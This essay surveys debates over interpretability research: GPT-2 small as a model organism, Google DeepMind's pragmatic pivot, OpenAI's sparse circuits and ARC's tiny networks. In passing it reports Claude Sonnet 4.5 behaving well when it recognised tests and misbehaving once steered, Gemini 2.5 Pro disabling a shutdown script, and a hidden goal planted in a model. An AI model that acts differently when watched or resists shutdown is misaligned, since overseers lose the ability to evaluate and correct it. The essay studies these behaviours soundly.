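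Researchers in other areas also defend the use of GPT-2 small. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compare it to the guinea pigs and white mice of biology. They trained GPT-2 small models on ordinary English and on artificial versions that no human language resembles, such as English with every sentence reversed. They chose the model because it is open, easy to control and similar in design to most language models, so they expect the results to transfer. They also argue that a much stronger model could learn the artificial languages by memorization alone, which would hide the effect they were studying.

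These two arguments conflict, because if a stronger model would not show the effect, the finding does not transfer to it, however similar its design. Wang and Ma's own data suggest that the effect can disappear. In one artificial language, the position of the word "not" depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. The final error on this language was 1.96 times that on ordinary English with a small training set, but 0.97 times with a much larger and more varied one. Wang and Ma trained each model only once and advise caution about all their comparisons. GPT-2 small may still be the right choice for detecting a weak preference, but then it is useful because it differs from stronger models.

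### Looking where the light is good

Critics complain that interpretability researchers choose problems because they are easy to study. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in a series of posts in 2023 that too much of the field's work explained simple tasks that suited its methods. He said researchers should test those methods on problems engineers need to solve.

Casper also set two challenges, each built around a small trained network. Entrants had to find the rule that produced the network's training labels and explain how the network itself assigned labels. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes one team's answer to the transformer challenge. The team explained how the network chose its labels but did not find the original rule, and argued that nobody could realistically recover it because the network had never learned it.

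Casper's use of small networks helps clarify the complaint. A toy network can be a fair test if someone else chooses the task and the researchers have to explain whatever they find. The complaint is about researchers choosing both the task and the network, then publishing only the cases that turn out clean.

Defenders of small networks reply that a method is unlikely to explain a large model fully if it cannot explain a tiny one. This is convincing for methods that aim at complete explanations, but less so for methods that only rank parts by importance, since simple attribution patching did much better on GPT-2 small than on tiny constructed networks. Another common reply is that small cases teach people how to check an explanation. That seems right to me, but it does not settle how much research effort small cases deserve.

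### Google DeepMind changes direction

In September 2025, Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The team measures its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a future problem.

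The team gave several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviours worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested. The team was disappointed by the results of reverse-engineering, including its own. Existing techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years, so it valued work that would be useful soon.

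Its account of sparse autoencoders is the clearest testimony that a metric had misdirected research. The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The team improved this accuracy but could not say what the improvement meant, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

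The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on a specific task. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

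Google DeepMind recommends that exploratory projects start from settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It leaves toy models, GPT-2 small and purpose-built model organisms off its list of such settings because researchers could too easily spend their time on quirks that do not generalise. It still accepts projects that use them if the project has a convincing goal and test. One of its own examples of a proxy task is finding a hidden goal planted in a model, but it notes that in the best-known version the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

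### One steering vector as the new example

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. In simplified form,

v = activations on "you're in a test" − activations on "you are talking to a real user"

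new activations = old activations − s × v,

where s sets the strength of the change. With this direction subtracted, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. A single pair of prompts had worked better than features from sparse autoencoders, despite years of effort on the latter.

Subtracting v could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour if v also contained something related to misalignment. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it.

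The case supports simple methods more strongly than it supports choosing a proxy task first. According to the same account, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way. The team's study of shutdown is a better example of the team's advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team could investigate this by reading the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the network. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and when the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

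One critic replied under the announcement that the most important discoveries rarely have a predictable use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. The history of *C. elegans* gives this some support, since the researchers who discovered RNA interference were not looking for it. Google DeepMind concedes that the critic might be right and reports disagreement within the team. It argues that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

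Other critics worry about the tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the change but warns that a proxy task tends to drift further from its purpose the harder people optimise it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure. Computer chess is the obvious warning, because winning displaced understanding there. The team recognises the danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now", and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their test could mislead them.

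### The case for complete explanations

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao argues that full understanding remains a reasonable goal and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. One reason to want full understanding is that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going wrong in a model. A commenter objected that no person could fully understand AI systems, because they absorb too much of the world's detail for anyone to hold in mind. The commenter allowed that Gao might mean something weaker, such as being able to answer any particular question given enough time.

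Gao's evidence includes OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes its role hard to isolate. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. For simple behaviours, the team found small, understandable circuits that were enough to produce the behaviour. OpenAI hopes this approach will lead to larger systems with understandable mechanisms.

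Training a sparse model makes the subject easier to study by changing it, as Calvin Bridges did when he bred flies that gave clean genetic results. A circuit in a sparse model therefore does not by itself show how an ordinary model does the same task. That matters less if developers can eventually build useful models this way, but Google DeepMind sees no sign yet that such techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

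The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain neural networks, thinks the field has studied small networks too little. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but still does not fully understand one with 432 despite a lot of work.

Its simplest worked case has ten parameters. The network reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. After reading x, it stores two values:

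p = max(x, 0) and q = max(−x, 0).

After reading y, it replaces them with

p = max(y − x, 0) and q = max(x − y, 0).

It then gives the first position a score of p − q and the second a score of q − p. If the numbers are 3 and 5, p is 2 and q is 0, so the first position, which holds the smaller number, scores 2 and the second scores −2.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but in some cases it weighs x and y very slightly differently, by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes a mistake when the two numbers are almost equal. From the weights alone, ARC calculated an error rate of

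1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

very close to the rate it measured. Getting an estimate that precise by testing random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of them.

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of this kind, worked out from the network's structure. In practice, it judges the estimate by whether it is at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC has a stricter standard, which counts in bits the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained or has to check (one bit is one yes-or-no fact). The ten-parameter network needed about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between them, and 22 for the two places where the weights nearly match. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly had to get about that many bits right.

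The 432-parameter network picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one. This was enough to design a larger network by hand that scores 99 percent. ARC still cannot estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing can, so it considers the work incomplete, though many circuit papers would present it as a success.

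ARC argues that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such models fully should first be able to explain networks this small. Partial explanations of large models could still be useful, and ARC does not claim otherwise. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the wider programme an ambitious bet on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

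### Four ideas of progress

These researchers disagree partly because they have different standards for progress. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* adds another, which is whether experts can use an explanation to find a model's errors and whether automated tools can then fix them.

| Approach | What counts as progress | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks on current models | Success on a test that stands for a future safety problem | The test drifts away from the problem |
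| Sparse circuits | Simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a behaviour | The circuits are simple only because of how the model was trained |
| Tiny networks | Estimates from the weights that match random testing | The method never becomes practical for large models |
| Finding and fixing errors | Corrections that work | A correction works for reasons the explanation misses |

The same result can therefore count as a success for one group and a failure for another. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment usefully changed the model's behaviour but explained almost nothing about how the model recognises a test. ARC's ten-parameter analysis did the reverse. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the practical and ambitious camps each get something important right but also miss something.

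### Reasons given and reasons that operated

These statements show which reasons researchers are willing to give in public, but other reasons may have decided their choices. Nanda recommended toy language models for their scientific value and also made them very easy to use, and his readers probably could not have said which mattered more to them. Google DeepMind denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google. The denial may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and the team's access to advanced models and training records makes practical work more attractive there than it would be elsewhere.

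The statements also come from a small and unusual group. Another commenter on the announcement, a long-standing sceptic, remarked that most people change direction quietly, and blamed the earlier dominance of reverse-engineering on too much deference to a few admired researchers. If that is right, some of the influence that seems to come from the textbook examples really comes from the researchers who published them. The two are hard to separate, because Nanda co-wrote two of the textbook results, created the software, recommended the reading, proposed the problems and later led the change of direction.

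Researchers' behaviour could provide evidence that their own statements cannot. When TransformerLens adds support for a model, for instance, the model becomes easier to study but no more scientifically interesting. A sharp rise in papers on it soon afterwards would suggest that inconvenience had been holding researchers back, whatever reasons they gave. One small sign of this kind of pull is that a reader told ARC its post had "nerd-sniped" them into interpreting one of the models.

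The change at Google DeepMind is good evidence against strong lock-in, the idea that researchers cannot leave their standard examples once they have invested in them. Nanda had invested as much in them as anyone, and within three years his team was advising people not to begin exploratory work on GPT-2 small. The change is weaker evidence about the rest of the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the practical approach, and Wiblin estimates that the whole field numbers in the hundreds. Students were still learning on toy networks in 2026, and a student without access to a large model has fewer alternatives than a team at Google.

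Researchers who stop using one example may adopt another. Google DeepMind begins its argument with the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Nanda began his talk with it, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites it as sufficient proof that simple tools can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss.
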